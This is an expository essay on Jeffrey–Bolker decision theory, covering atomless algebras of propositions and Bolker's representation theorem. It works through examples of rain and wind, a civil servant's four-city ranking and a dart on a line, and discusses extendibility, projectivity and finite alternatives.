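# Atomless algebras of propositions: preference without maximally specific worlds

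## Ranking propositions: algebras, atoms and Bolker's theorem

Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory is a mathematical theory of rational preference. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem it rests on. Like other versions of expected utility theory, it describes an agent with two sets of numbers, one for how strongly the agent believes things and one for how much the agent wants them. Most versions assign a utility to each final outcome and calculate the value of everything else from those utilities. Jeffrey instead assigned both numbers to propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow". The agent ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that they are true, and a proposition's desirability is the number that measures this.

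Bolker's theorem gives conditions under which such numbers exist for a given ranking. One condition is that every proposition other than a contradiction can be divided into more specific ones, without end. No proposition in the theory therefore describes a complete world, meaning a way things could be that settles every proposition as true or false. The agent still has beliefs and preferences, but the theory does not assign utilities to fully specified worlds. Whether this is more than a mathematical convenience depends on exactly what the theorem assumes.

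### Rain, wind and their combinations

Suppose an agent wonders whether it will rain tomorrow and whether it will be windy. These two questions have four joint answers: rain with wind, rain without wind, wind without rain, and neither. Any other proposition about rain and wind joins some of these four with "or". For instance, "it rains" is "rain with wind or rain without wind". Each proposition either includes or excludes each joint answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 propositions. The one that includes all four is the necessary truth, ⊤, and the one that includes none is the contradiction, ⊥.

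These sixteen propositions form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), so applying these operations to members always gives another member. Logically equivalent sentences, such as "it is not both dry and calm" and "it rains or it is windy", count as one proposition.

The four joint answers are the atoms of this algebra. An atom is a non-contradictory proposition that nothing in the algebra divides into two more specific non-contradictory ones, so whether a proposition is an atom depends on the algebra. If the agent also asks whether it will be warm or cold, each of the four atoms, such as "rain with wind", splits in two, and the larger algebra has eight atoms and 256 propositions.

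John Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) defines an algebra as atomless when, for every A other than ⊥, it contains some B that entails A, differs from A and is not ⊥. No finite algebra meets this condition, because repeatedly splitting a proposition would eventually exhaust the algebra. The usual argument that a richer algebra could meet it is that any way in which a proposition can be true divides again according to how some coin would land if someone tossed it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*). Adding one toss only produces smaller atoms, so the atoms disappear only when the algebra includes propositions about every finite number of tosses.

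Bolker's theorem also requires the algebra to be complete, which means that it contains the disjunction of any collection of its members, even an infinite one. (This is unrelated to the completeness of worlds.) Propositions about finitely many tosses form an atomless algebra that is not complete. It contains "the first head comes on toss 2", "the first head comes on toss 4", and so on through the even numbers, but not their disjunction, "the first head comes on an even toss", because no fixed number of tosses is always enough to settle it. No other member can serve as the disjunction either, because any member that covers all the even cases also covers some late odd ones, and removing one of those gives a narrower member that still covers all the even cases.

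The regions of a line segment form an algebra with both properties if we treat two regions as the same proposition when they differ only by a set of zero length. Every region that has length divides into smaller ones, and infinite disjunctions of regions are also in the algebra. A single point has zero length, so it counts as the same proposition as the empty region, ⊥.

### From probability and value to desirability

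Probability, P, runs from 0 for ⊥ to 1 for ⊤, and it adds up: if A and B are incompatible, P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B). Desirability, des, does not add up. If a sunny day would be worth 9 and a cloudy one 5, nobody thinks that "sunny or cloudy" is worth 14. What adds up is the product of the two, the value measure v(A) = P(A) × des(A), which Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk that borrowed the title of Jeffrey's book, called "discounted desirability". So for incompatible A and B, v(A ∨ B) = v(A) + v(B), and dividing by the probability of A ∨ B gives the formula at the centre of the theory:

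des(A ∨ B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In words, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, each weighted by the probability of that proposition given that A or B is true. Here are some example numbers for the rain-and-wind agent, who is planning a long walk.

| | P | des | v = P × des |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain with wind | 0.1 | −10 | −1.0 |
| rain without wind | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
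| wind without rain | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 |

The desirability of rain is (−1.0 − 0.6) / (0.1 + 0.3) = −4. That is nearer to −2 than to −10, because the agent thinks windless rain three times as likely as rain with wind. By the same method dry weather comes out at 5.4 / 0.6 = 9, wind at −0.6 / 0.2 = −3, and ⊤ at 3.8. To learn ⊤ is to learn nothing, so 3.8 marks the agent's prospects as they stand. Dry weather would be good news and rain bad news. (Broome shifts the scale so that ⊤ sits at zero, and then good news is positive and bad news negative.)

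These figures depend on both beliefs and wants. If the probabilities of the two kinds of rain are swapped, the desirability of rain drops to (−3.0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −8, although the agent likes each kind as much as before. The figures in the table are no more basic than the ones computed from them. Suppose windless rain divides into a warm kind, with probability 0.1 and desirability 1, and a cold kind, with probability 0.2 and desirability −3.5. Then its value is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 and its desirability is −2, as in the table. The −2 is therefore an average, and in an atomless algebra so are the 1 and the −3.5.

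### Bolker's axioms

So far we have derived the ranking from a probability and a utility. A representation theorem starts from the ranking alone and shows that, if the ranking obeys certain axioms, a probability and a utility exist that reproduce it. Write A ≽ B when the agent ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B when the agent ranks A strictly higher, and A ∼ B when the agent is indifferent. The ranking does not include the contradiction.

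The ranking must be a complete ordering, meaning that for any A, B and C other than ⊥, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Requiring the agent to compare every pair is a strong demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent really must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Following Jeffrey, many decision theorists allow gaps in the ranking, provided they can be filled without violating the other requirements.

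The second axiom is averaging. For incompatible A and B:

if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A ∨ B) ≻ B; if A ∼ B, then A ∼ (A ∨ B) ∼ B.

If rain with wind is worse than rain without it, rain itself has to rank between the two. This requirement is weaker than the much-disputed independence axiom of other theories, in which an agent has to rank mixtures of two prospects in any proportions. Here, as Broome points out, propositions keep their own probabilities when they are combined, and no one can assign new ones.

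Impartiality is harder to grasp. Let A, B and C be pairwise incompatible, with A ∼ B but not A ∼ C.

If (A ∨ C) ∼ (B ∨ C), then (A ∨ D) ∼ (B ∨ D) for every D incompatible with both A and B.

The impartiality axiom requires a test for equal probability to give the same answer whichever third proposition it uses. Suppose A and B both have desirability 2, but P(A) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.2. Add an alternative C, with probability 0.1 and desirability 8. Then A ∨ C has desirability 5 and B ∨ C only 4, because the less probable proposition dilutes C less. If D, with probability 0.1 and desirability −4, replaces C, then A ∨ D has desirability −1 and B ∨ D has 0. The order is reversed, but the agent is not indifferent in either case, so both tests show that A and B are not equally probable.

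Few people find this axiom compelling in itself. Jeffrey conceded in 1965, "The axiom is there because we need it". Bolker called impartiality a thin disguise for fair coins. Broome objects that the axiom can be explained only by assuming the averaging formula it is supposed to help derive, though he adds that an axiom in the standard rival theory, by the statistician Leonard Savage, has the same problem.

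Looking back on his own work in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker shows how much the proof needs impartiality. For a number x and a proposition A, the quantity x·P(A) − v(A) is zero exactly when x equals des(A). Without impartiality, Bolker could use averaging and some continuity assumptions to prove that a similar function exists. For each x, this function is additive over incompatible propositions. For each A, it increases with x and crosses zero at one point, which serves as the desirability of A. But it may increase along a curve, in which case it may not determine a single probability for A. With impartiality, one can choose the function so that it increases along a straight line for every A, with slope P(A) and height −v(A) at x = 0.

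The last axiom is continuity. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be ever wider propositions whose disjunction is A, or ever narrower ones whose conjunction is A, where A is not ⊥.

If B ≻ A ≻ C, then B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C for all large enough n.

If an agent ranks "the first head comes on an even toss" between B and C, then for large enough n the agent must also rank "the first head comes on an even toss no later than toss n" between B and C.

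### The existence theorem

Broome states Bolker's result as follows. Take a complete atomless Boolean algebra, and a ranking of its members other than ⊥ that obeys the axioms. Then there exist a probability measure P and a signed measure v (one that may take negative values) such that, for all A and B other than ⊥,

A ≽ B if and only if v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

The quotient v(A)/P(A) is des(A), and the formula for "A or B" follows because P and v are both additive. The proof uses endless division to get propositions small enough to measure others by. It is a difficult proof, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, doubt that any student-friendly introduction to it exists.

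Unless desirability is unbounded both above and below, pairs other than the theorem's P and des fit the same ranking, and these pairs can disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. Causal decision theorists also object that the theory fails to distinguish evidence that a good result will come from the power to bring it about. Broome thinks this objection counts against a theory of choice but not against a theory of valuation.

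Bolker studied averaging relations in the hope of proving theorems about the algebras of quantum mechanics, though he says he never came close. His 1965 Harvard dissertation became *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), and he then stated and interpreted the result for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Jeffrey contributed the idea of ranking propositions and the interpretation of the quotient as desirability. He says in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's theorem predated his own book and made it possible.

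### Nothing possible has probability zero

In Bolker's theorem, every proposition except ⊥ has positive probability. Suppose P(B) = 0, and let A be incompatible with B and ranked above it. The formula then gives des(A ∨ B) = des(A), so the agent is indifferent between A and A ∨ B. But by averaging, the agent must rank A strictly above A ∨ B. The same contradiction arises if A ranks below B, so B must be ⊥.

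According to Broome, Bolker's defence was that an agent can leave propositions of probability zero out of the algebra. Broome accepts this for one person, but notes that when several people rank the same algebra, this requires the substantive assumption that they all give probability zero to the same propositions.

The restriction also limits how many mutually incompatible alternatives an agent can rank. At most one can have probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on, so those with positive probability are countable, meaning they can be listed in a sequence. The exact points where a dart might land on a line are uncountable, so all but countably many of the propositions "it lands exactly here" must equal ⊥.

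Is P also countably additive? That is, does the probability of an infinite disjunction of incompatible propositions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on equal the infinite sum of their probabilities? Finite additivity guarantees this only for finitely many. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, state Bolker's theorem with a "finitely additive" probability. This is not false, since a countably additive probability is finitely additive too, but it claims less than the axioms deliver. (The footnote that they attach, on uniqueness, also conflicts with Broome's statement, so the wording may just be loose.)

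Villegas proved a closely related theorem in 1964, which Bolker cited. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie, 2025) summarises it as saying that if a ranking of events by likelihood satisfies the usual axioms and a continuity axiom, and there are no atoms, then exactly one probability measure represents the ranking. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie, 2019) generalises Villegas's work and describes the resulting probability as countably additive.

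For Bolker's axioms a short calculation settles the matter. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on now be ever narrower propositions whose conjunction is ⊥. Given finite additivity, countable additivity amounts to the claim that P(Aₙ) then shrinks to zero. Pick some B incompatible with the Aₙ. The propositions B ∨ Aₙ narrow down to B, so by continuity des(B ∨ Aₙ) approaches des(B). By the formula, the gap between them is

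[v(Aₙ) − des(B)P(Aₙ)] / [P(B) + P(Aₙ)].

The denominator is never more than 1, so the numerator must go to zero. The same is true for another proposition B′ that is also incompatible with the Aₙ but differs from B in desirability. Subtracting one numerator from the other leaves [des(B) − des(B′)] × P(Aₙ), which must also go to zero. The first factor is fixed and nonzero, so P(Aₙ) goes to zero. An agent who is not indifferent between all propositions will always have such a B and B′, at least once the Aₙ are narrow enough. The probability in Bolker's theorem is therefore countably additive, except in the trivial case of an agent with no preferences.

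### What the assumption of no atoms does not imply

Bolker's proof assumes an algebra without atoms. People often confuse this assumption with the claims that rationality requires such an algebra and that there are no possible worlds, but neither is part of the theorem. An agent whose algebra has atoms can still have probabilities and desirabilities, as the walker above did with four atoms. However, it may not be possible to recover these numbers from the agent's ranking.

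The claim that rationality requires an atomless algebra needs its own argument. The Stanford entry lists atomlessness among the "structural assumptions" needed for the proof, separately from conditions on preference such as averaging. The coin example shows that an agent could always draw one more distinction, but not that it is a mistake to stop. Someone who ranks "rain" below both kinds of rain is confused, whereas someone who has never considered the ten-thousandth toss of a coin is not. A defender of the requirement could borrow Jeffrey's answer about gaps in a ranking, and ask only that the agent's preferences extend to some atomless algebra without breaking the axioms. This weaker requirement is more plausible, but an agent whose own algebra has four atoms can meet it.

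Broome describes a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and later observes that an atomless algebra cannot contain a set with just one world in it. The agent therefore has no proposition true at exactly one world to rank. Broome's two claims are consistent, just as a line can consist of points although no single point has length. Bolker's standard example begins with a utility for each point and obtains the value of a proposition by integrating over the points inside it. One can use the theorem without settling the metaphysical question of whether possible worlds exist.

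## Four possibilities: how the theorem fails when propositions have atoms

A civil servant is waiting to hear whether her next posting is to Aberdeen (a) or Bristol (b), and she would prefer Aberdeen. If she draws no other distinctions, her algebra has two atoms and, apart from the contradiction, three propositions: a, b and ⊤. By averaging, she must rank them a ≻ ⊤ ≻ b. If a has desirability 1 and b has desirability 0, the desirability of ⊤ is P(a), so any probability strictly between 0 and 1 gives this ranking. She would have the same preferences whether she was almost certain of Aberdeen or almost certain of Bristol, so we can't infer from them how likely she thinks each posting is.

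In this case P and des exist, but there are far too many of them. With four atoms, a ranking can satisfy all the preference axioms in Bolker's theorem and still have no P and des.

### Fifteen propositions in order

Add two more cities, Carlisle (c) and Dundee (d), and suppose she will go to exactly one of the four. Write bd for "Bristol or Dundee", and so on, so that abcd is ⊤. There are fifteen propositions other than ⊥. In this worked example she ranks them in the order of the following scores:

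d 10, bd 8, ad 7, abd 6.5, a 6, acd 5.8, cd 5.7, abcd 5.6, ab 5.5, bcd 5.3, b 5, abc 4, bc 3, ac 2, c 0.

The scores only mark positions in the order. They are not utilities, and nothing below depends on the size of the gaps.

Averaging requires that whenever a proposition splits into two incompatible parts, it ranks between them. There are 25 such splits to check.

| Proposition | Score | Parts it must lie between |
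|---|---|---|
| ab | 5.5 | a 6, b 5 |
| ac | 2 | a 6, c 0 |
| ad | 7 | d 10, a 6 |
| bc | 3 | b 5, c 0 |
| bd | 8 | d 10, b 5 |
| cd | 5.7 | d 10, c 0 |
| abc | 4 | a 6, bc 3; b 5, ac 2; ab 5.5, c 0 |
| abd | 6.5 | bd 8, a 6; ad 7, b 5; d 10, ab 5.5 |
| acd | 5.8 | a 6, cd 5.7; ad 7, c 0; d 10, ac 2 |
| bcd | 5.3 | cd 5.7, b 5; bd 8, c 0; d 10, bc 3 |
| abcd | 5.6 | a 6, bcd 5.3; acd 5.8, b 5; abd 6.5, c 0; d 10, abc 4; cd 5.7, ab 5.5; bd 8, ac 2; ad 7, bc 3 |

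All 25 are in order. Impartiality applies only when the agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, and she is never indifferent between two different propositions, so the axiom holds vacuously. Continuity also holds trivially. If each proposition in a sequence is at least as wide as the last, the sequence must eventually stop widening, because the algebra has only sixteen members, and from then on it equals its limit. The algebra is complete because any collection of its members is finite. The only hypothesis of the theorem that fails is that the algebra has no atoms.

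### Why no probability fits

Suppose there were a P and a des for this ranking. She ranks bc above ac, which means that she would rather hear "Bristol or Carlisle" than "Aberdeen or Carlisle", although she prefers Aberdeen to Bristol. We may choose the zero of desirability freely, so put it at Carlisle, her worst city. Then

des(ac) = des(a) × P(a) / [P(a) + P(c)]

des(bc) = des(b) × P(b) / [P(b) + P(c)]

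and des(a) > des(b) > 0. If P(a) were at least as large as P(b), the fraction for Aberdeen would be at least as large as the fraction for Bristol. It would also multiply a larger number, and ac would come out above bc. So P(b) must be greater than P(a). Her preference makes sense only if Bristol is the likelier posting, because then "Bristol or Carlisle" leaves less room for Carlisle.

She also ranks bd above ad. We can set the zero at Dundee, her best city, without changing the probabilities or the order. Then des(a) and des(b) are both negative, and des(b) is lower. If P(b) were at least as large as P(a), Bristol would have at least as large a share of bd as Aberdeen has of ad, and she would rank bd below ad. So P(b) must be less than P(a), and no P can satisfy both requirements.

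If the neighbours ad and bd swap places and the rest of the ranking stays the same, probabilities and desirabilities can represent it. Desirabilities of 10 for d, 6 for a, 5 for b and 0 for c work, with probabilities of 0.17, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.13 respectively. In the new order, the desirabilities of the fifteen propositions are 10, 7.84, 6.27, 6.21, 6, 5.80, 5.67, 5.40, 5.29, 5.25, 5, 4.46, 3.97, 3.64 and 0. Both the original ranking and the new one satisfy the axioms.

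Four is the smallest number of atoms for which this can happen. With three atoms ranked a ≻ b ≻ c, averaging settles the whole order once we know where ac ranks, and we can always give ac that rank by adjusting one probability (that of c if ac ranks above b, that of a if it ranks below). Ties between atoms cause no extra difficulty.

### The importance of exact ties

The impartiality axiom is supposed to prevent this kind of clash, in which Bristol seems likelier than Aberdeen when we test the two with Carlisle and less likely when we test them with Dundee. It doesn't apply here because it covers only propositions that the agent ranks exactly equal, and she ranks Aberdeen above Bristol. In an atomless algebra, we can always find exact ties because we can divide propositions as finely as we need. If the algebra has atoms, the agent may have no ties at all, in which case impartiality doesn't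 constrain her preferences.

A ranking without ties can still have a representation, as the walker's ranking of combinations of rain and wind does. So, given the theorem's other axioms, atomlessness is sufficient for preferences to have a representation, but not necessary.

However, the walker's ranking does not determine the probabilities and desirabilities. If we raise the probability of rain with wind from 0.10 to 0.11 and lower the probability of dry, calm weather from 0.50 to 0.49, all fifteen propositions stay in the same order. Whenever a finite ranking without ties has a representation, we can change each probability and desirability separately, by small enough amounts, without changing the ranking.

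Even in an atomless algebra there is some freedom left, but Bolker's uniqueness theorem confines it tightly. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of the theories of rational choice proposed up to 1980, sets out the permitted changes. If we put the zero of desirability at ⊤, every other probability that fits the ranking has the form

P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + k × des(A)]

for some single number k that keeps all the probabilities positive. Two propositions with the same desirability therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities whatever k is. An outside observer who knows only the ranking can say that one of them is, for example, three times as likely as the other. The change to the walker's probabilities is not of this form, since it altered the probabilities of two atoms and left the other two alone, although none of the four has the same desirability as ⊤. As Fishburn says, Bolker's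 strong uniqueness results do not apply to finite algebras.

### Could she go on drawing distinctions?

No real agent considers infinitely many propositions, which is an obvious objection to the theorem. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the agent does not have to. His extended version of Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent can compare every pair of propositions and that there are no atoms, but an agent could violate these assumptions and still have a P and a des. He considers both plausible requirements of rationality if they require only that the agent's ranking can be extended to satisfy them. The civil servant's algebra may therefore have only four atoms, provided that her ranking can be extended to an atomless algebra without violating the other axioms.

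Joyce does not think this defence can rescue every convenient assumption. Fishburn's conditional decision theory, for example, needs acts that can offset any good or bad event. Joyce's example is an act that would leave someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. No such act exists, and a reasonable agent has no reason to extend her preferences to one. But anyone can add a coin toss to the possibilities she already considers.

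Bradley (2015) takes a similar view in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. He denies that rationality requires opinions about everything, or even awareness of every possibility, and he tries to base a theory of limited agents on preferences that are "coherently extendable".

Requiring extendibility rules out the civil servant's original ranking, because that ranking can't be extended to a complete atomless algebra in which all the axioms hold. If it could, Bolker's theorem would give a P and a des for the larger algebra, and these would also fit her ranking of the original fifteen propositions. But no P and des fit that ranking.

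Conversely, any finite ranking that has a P and a des can be extended. We can lay its atoms along a line segment, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and assign every point in a stretch the desirability of its atom. We then rank regions of the segment by their average desirability. The regions form a complete atomless algebra in which the axioms hold, and the original propositions keep their order. So a ranking of a finite algebra is extendible exactly when it is representable.

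The demand that an agent be able to go on drawing distinctions is therefore stronger than it sounds. For the civil servant, it amounts to requiring that a probability and a desirability exist for the agent's preferences, which the theorem was meant to prove from more basic principles. Someone who finds impartiality unconvincing will not accept it merely because it is applied to preferences the agent does not yet have. So it is fair to ask whether anything is wrong with the original ranking apart from its failure to extend.

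Her preferences violate a principle that decision theorists call stochastic dominance, and showing this requires neither impartiality nor the formula for desirability. If she thinks Aberdeen at least as likely as Bristol, then "Aberdeen or Carlisle" gives her at least as good a chance of escaping Carlisle as "Bristol or Carlisle" does, and a better city if she escapes. Yet she prefers to hear "Bristol or Carlisle". If she thinks Bristol likelier, then "Aberdeen or Dundee" gives her a better chance of Dundee than "Bristol or Dundee" does, and a better city if she misses it. Yet she prefers to hear "Bristol or Dundee". So whatever she believes about Aberdeen and Bristol, one of her preferences is for news that is worse in one respect and no better in the other. Even people who are averse to risk in ways that expected utility theory does not allow can accept the principle she violates.

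She might answer that Aberdeen is a different prospect in each case, perhaps because "Aberdeen or Carlisle" suggests a dull job there and "Aberdeen or Dundee" an interesting one. But both propositions include every way of being posted to Aberdeen, so neither singles out the dull job or the interesting one.

A better answer is that she has no opinion about which city is likelier. Then she has no basis for both preferences, since they require opposite views of the odds. She could withdraw her comparison of ad with bd and, because they are neighbours in the ranking, keep all her other preferences. The probabilities given above for the repaired ranking show that these remaining preferences can be extended. Joyce and Bradley would both allow this kind of gap.

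The four-atom ranking is therefore irrational on grounds that do not presuppose the theorem. Other finite rankings without an extension may not be irrational for such a simple reason. With more atoms, a ranking might respect dominance and still have no extension, because its comparisons imply probability ratios that cannot all hold together. The case against such a ranking would rest on the much less compelling axiom of impartiality, or something close to it.

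### Axioms for finite algebras

Instead of asking what would happen in a larger algebra, one can look for axioms that pick out the representable rankings of a finite one. Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, did this, and Fishburn reports that his conditions are both necessary and sufficient. The main one is a condition that Domotor called projectivity. To state it, write

G(A, B) = P(A)v(B) − P(B)v(A) = P(A)P(B)[des(B) − des(A)].

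G(A, B) is positive exactly when B ranks above A, zero when they tie, and negative when B ranks below A. Now take several products, each of two such quantities, and suppose they add up to zero:

G(A₁, B₁) × G(C₁, D₁) + … + G(Aₙ, Bₙ) × G(Cₙ, Dₙ) = 0.

Suppose also that Bᵢ ranks at least as high as Aᵢ in every term, and that Dᵢ ranks at least as high as Cᵢ in every term except the last. Then, according to projectivity, Cₙ must rank at least as high as Dₙ, because none of the earlier products is negative and so the last cannot be positive.

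The difficulty is to know that a sum is zero when all we have is a ranking. But G adds up over incompatible propositions in each of its two places, so some sums cancel out whatever P and v may be. The following sum, which is a worked illustration and not Domotor's own, is one of them:

G(ac, bc) × G(a, d) + G(ad, bd) × G(c, a) + G(b, a) × G(a, d) + G(b, a) × G(c, a) + G(b, a) × G(c, d) = 0.

Readers can check it with any numbers. With equal probabilities, and desirabilities of 6, 5, 0 and 10 for a, b, c and d, the five products are −8, −12, 4, 6 and 10, each multiplied by 1/256, and they add up to zero. But in the civil servant's ranking, bc is above ac, bd is above ad, d is above a and c, and a is above b and c. All five products would therefore have to be positive, and five positive numbers cannot add up to zero. So projectivity excludes her ranking, and the argument uses only propositions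 she has considered.

The drawback is an axiom that hardly anyone would accept on reading it. Fishburn says that it has little intuitive appeal, although it illuminates the mathematical structure. He sees this as a general problem, because a theory with simple, compelling axioms usually has to assume a rich structure of propositions or acts, and a theory that fits the sparse structures of real decisions exactly needs complicated axioms. Bolker assumed a rich structure and Domotor accepted complicated axioms. The dominance argument is easier to accept than the five-term sum, but it deals with only one example, while projectivity covers every finite ranking, with no limit on the number of terms.

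### Asking about belief as well as preference

These results are all attempts to recover an agent's beliefs from her preferences alone. Joyce thinks this is a mistake, because trying to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire leads to an unacceptable pragmatism and forces theorists to assume too much structure in preferences. He starts instead with two rankings of propositions, one by how good they would be as news and one by how likely they are. Neither ranking is defined in terms of the other, so comparative belief is a second primitive of the theory.

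The second ranking, by likelihood, helps only slightly for the civil servant with two atoms. If she thinks Aberdeen is likelier than Bristol, we learn only that P(a) is above one half. With four atoms, the second ranking lets us state the dominance argument without numbers, as a principle connecting the two rankings: if a is better than b, b is better than c, and a is at least as likely as b, then "a or c" is better than "b or c". A matching principle covers Dundee.

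Joyce connects his preference and likelihood rankings in a different way. His coherence axiom concerns two pairs of incompatible propositions, X₁ and X₂, and Y₁ and Y₂. The agent ranks X₁ above X₂, and is indifferent between X₁ and Y₁ and between X₂ and Y₂. If she thinks X₂ and Y₂ equally likely, the axiom requires her to rank "X₁ or X₂" at least as high as "Y₁ or Y₂" exactly when she thinks X₁ at least as likely as Y₁. Like impartiality, this axiom depends on ties. In the original four-atom ranking, a proposition ties only with itself, so the axiom is trivially true whatever she believes about the four cities.

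This is not a flaw in Joyce's theorem, because he still assumes that the algebra is atomless, now with respect to the likelihood ranking. With this second ranking, exactly one P fits, and des is settled apart from the choice of a unit and a zero, so the free number k in Bolker's result disappears. But the algebra is still infinite, and Joyce still needs the extendibility defence for it.

Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, uses the same two primitives to prove a theorem for a finite setting. There are finitely many states, exactly one of which obtains, and finitely many consequences. The agent ranks acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states, and separately ranks events by how confident she is of them. This is Savage's framework, not Jeffrey's algebra of propositions.

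Suppose an agent considers three states. She thinks s₁ exactly as likely as not, and s₂ likelier than s₃. Probabilities of 1/2, 2/5 and 1/10 fit these comparisons, and so do 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so her comparative beliefs do not determine her probabilities. Now suppose there are four prizes, each better than the one before by the same amount. If she is indifferent between moving up one prize in s₂ and moving up two in s₃, then s₂ must be twice as likely as s₃, which makes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Elliott treats such trades as exchange rates between states. The even spacing of consequences comes from Davidson and Suppes (1956), *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*.

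The theorem has eight conditions. In plain terms, they require the following:

- The agent can compare all acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- She prefers to stake a better prize on one event than on another exactly when she is more confident of it.
- Some event is exactly as likely, in her view, as its negation.
- Bets on such an event show the consequences to be evenly spaced.
- Only the number of steps gained or lost in each state matters to a comparison of acts.
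- A better consequence on any event that matters to her makes the whole act better.
- Exchange rates between events agree with one another.
- There is some least likely state (among those that matter) such that one step in any other state trades exactly for a whole number of steps in that one.

Under these conditions, exactly one probability function represents her preferences by expected utility, and it also matches her ranking of events by confidence. Her utilities are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero. The last of these conditions implies that every probability is a whole-number multiple of the smallest positive one.

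An agent can violate half of the conditions and still maximise expected utility with a unique probability. A later version of *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* counts the other four as necessary for the representation: the first two, the one about better consequences, and the one about exchange rates. Elliott wants to show that preferences can fix ratios of probability where comparative beliefs alone do not. For that he needs only a possible agent who satisfies the conditions, so he does not offer them as norms of rationality or as descriptions of real people.

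His theorem is of limited use for the complaint about finite agents. It shows that a finite agent's attitudes can determine her probabilities completely, so infinite divisibility is not the only way to get numbers out of rankings. But it requires exact ties that the civil servant lacks. She would need an event that she thinks exactly as likely as not and, for each state that matters, a trade of steps that leaves her exactly indifferent. The theorem also requires acts that attach any prize to any state. She ranks only news about where she will be posted, and no such news would give her Carlisle with the attractions of Dundee.

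## A dart thrown at a line: how division produces numbers

The civil servant's ranking had no exact ties, so impartiality could not constrain it. When an agent ranks the regions of a line, ties are easy to find, and an observer can use them to work out most of the agent's probabilities.

A player throws a dart at a line marked from 0 to 1. Landing at x is worth x to him, and he thinks the dart is equally likely to land in any two stretches of the same length. His propositions have the form "the dart lands in this region", where a region may consist of many separate pieces. The probability of a region is its length, and its desirability is the average position of the points in it. So [0.5, 0.7], the stretch from 0.5 to 0.7, has probability 0.2 and desirability 0.6, and its value v is their product, 0.12.

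This example assumes the numbers that Bolker's theorem is supposed to produce, so it can't prove the theorem. But it can show how an observer would recover those numbers from the player's ranking alone. The ties, tests and halvings below illustrate that recovery and aren't steps in Bolker's proof.

### Regions without points

Broome uses the same algebra for counterexamples about social preferences, and says that no simpler one exists. As before, regions that differ only by a set of zero length count as the same proposition, so "the dart lands at exactly 0.3" is ⊥.

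The algebra is atomless because any region with positive length can be cut in two. As a cutting point moves from left to right across the region, the length to its left grows continuously from zero to the length of the whole region, so at some position that length is exactly half of the whole.

To prove completeness, we need to show that every collection of regions has a disjunction. Unions of countably many regions from the collection have lengths of at most 1, so these lengths have a least upper bound. Some countable union reaches this bound, since we can merge a sequence of unions whose lengths approach it. That union is the disjunction of the whole collection, because if a region in the collection extended outside it by a positive length, adding that region would produce a countable union longer than the bound.

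The player is certain that the dart will land on the line, even though each exact landing place counts as ⊥. He has no proposition that picks out a single point, so he has not ruled out every place where the dart could land. The disjunction of all the propositions giving exact landing places is ⊥, whereas the union of all the points is the whole line. So for uncountable collections, a disjunction in the algebra need not match the union of the points.

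### Making a tie

The player ranks [0.8, 1], with desirability 0.9, above [0.5, 0.7], with desirability 0.6. We can make the better proposition worse by adding a bad stretch, [0, c], at the bottom of the line. With c = 0.1 the combination has desirability 0.617, and with c = 0.12 it has 0.585. The tie comes where

(0.18 + c²/2) / (0.2 + c) = 0.6,

which gives c = 0.6 − √0.24, or about 0.1101.

An observer who sees only the ranking can find the same tie. Let c be the largest number such that every smaller stretch leaves the combination above [0.5, 0.7]. The combinations for 0.1, 0.11, 0.1101 and so on get wider, and by completeness the algebra contains their limit. If the limit ranked below [0.5, 0.7], then by continuity the later combinations in the sequence would too, but they all rank above [0.5, 0.7]. If the limit ranked above [0.5, 0.7], then by continuity some slightly wider combinations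 would too, and c would not be the largest such number. So the limit ties with [0.5, 0.7].

Division alone would not have been enough to produce this tie. Suppose the player considers only regions made of finitely many intervals with fractions as endpoints. That algebra is atomless, but √0.24 is irrational, so no stretch [0, c] in it produces the tie. Other regions in it do, such as [0.2, 0.4] joined with [0.8, 1], which has desirability exactly 0.6. But we have to be lucky to find them, whereas in the complete algebra we can start with any good proposition and add bad ones until we reach the level we want.

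### Testing for equal probability

Let A be [0.1, 0.2] together with [0.8, 0.9], and let B be [0.4, 0.6]. Both have desirability 0.5, so the player is indifferent between them. To test whether he also thinks them equally likely, we join each with [0.9, 1]. Both combinations have desirability 0.65, so A and B pass the test. If we replace B with the shorter stretch [0.45, 0.55], which also has desirability 0.5, its combination with [0.9, 1] has desirability 0.725, so it fails.

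A bad third proposition gives the same result, as impartiality requires. A and B both fall to 0.35 when joined with [0, 0.1], and the shorter stretch falls to 0.275. The shorter stretch moves further than A and B whether the third proposition is good or bad, as it should if it is less probable.

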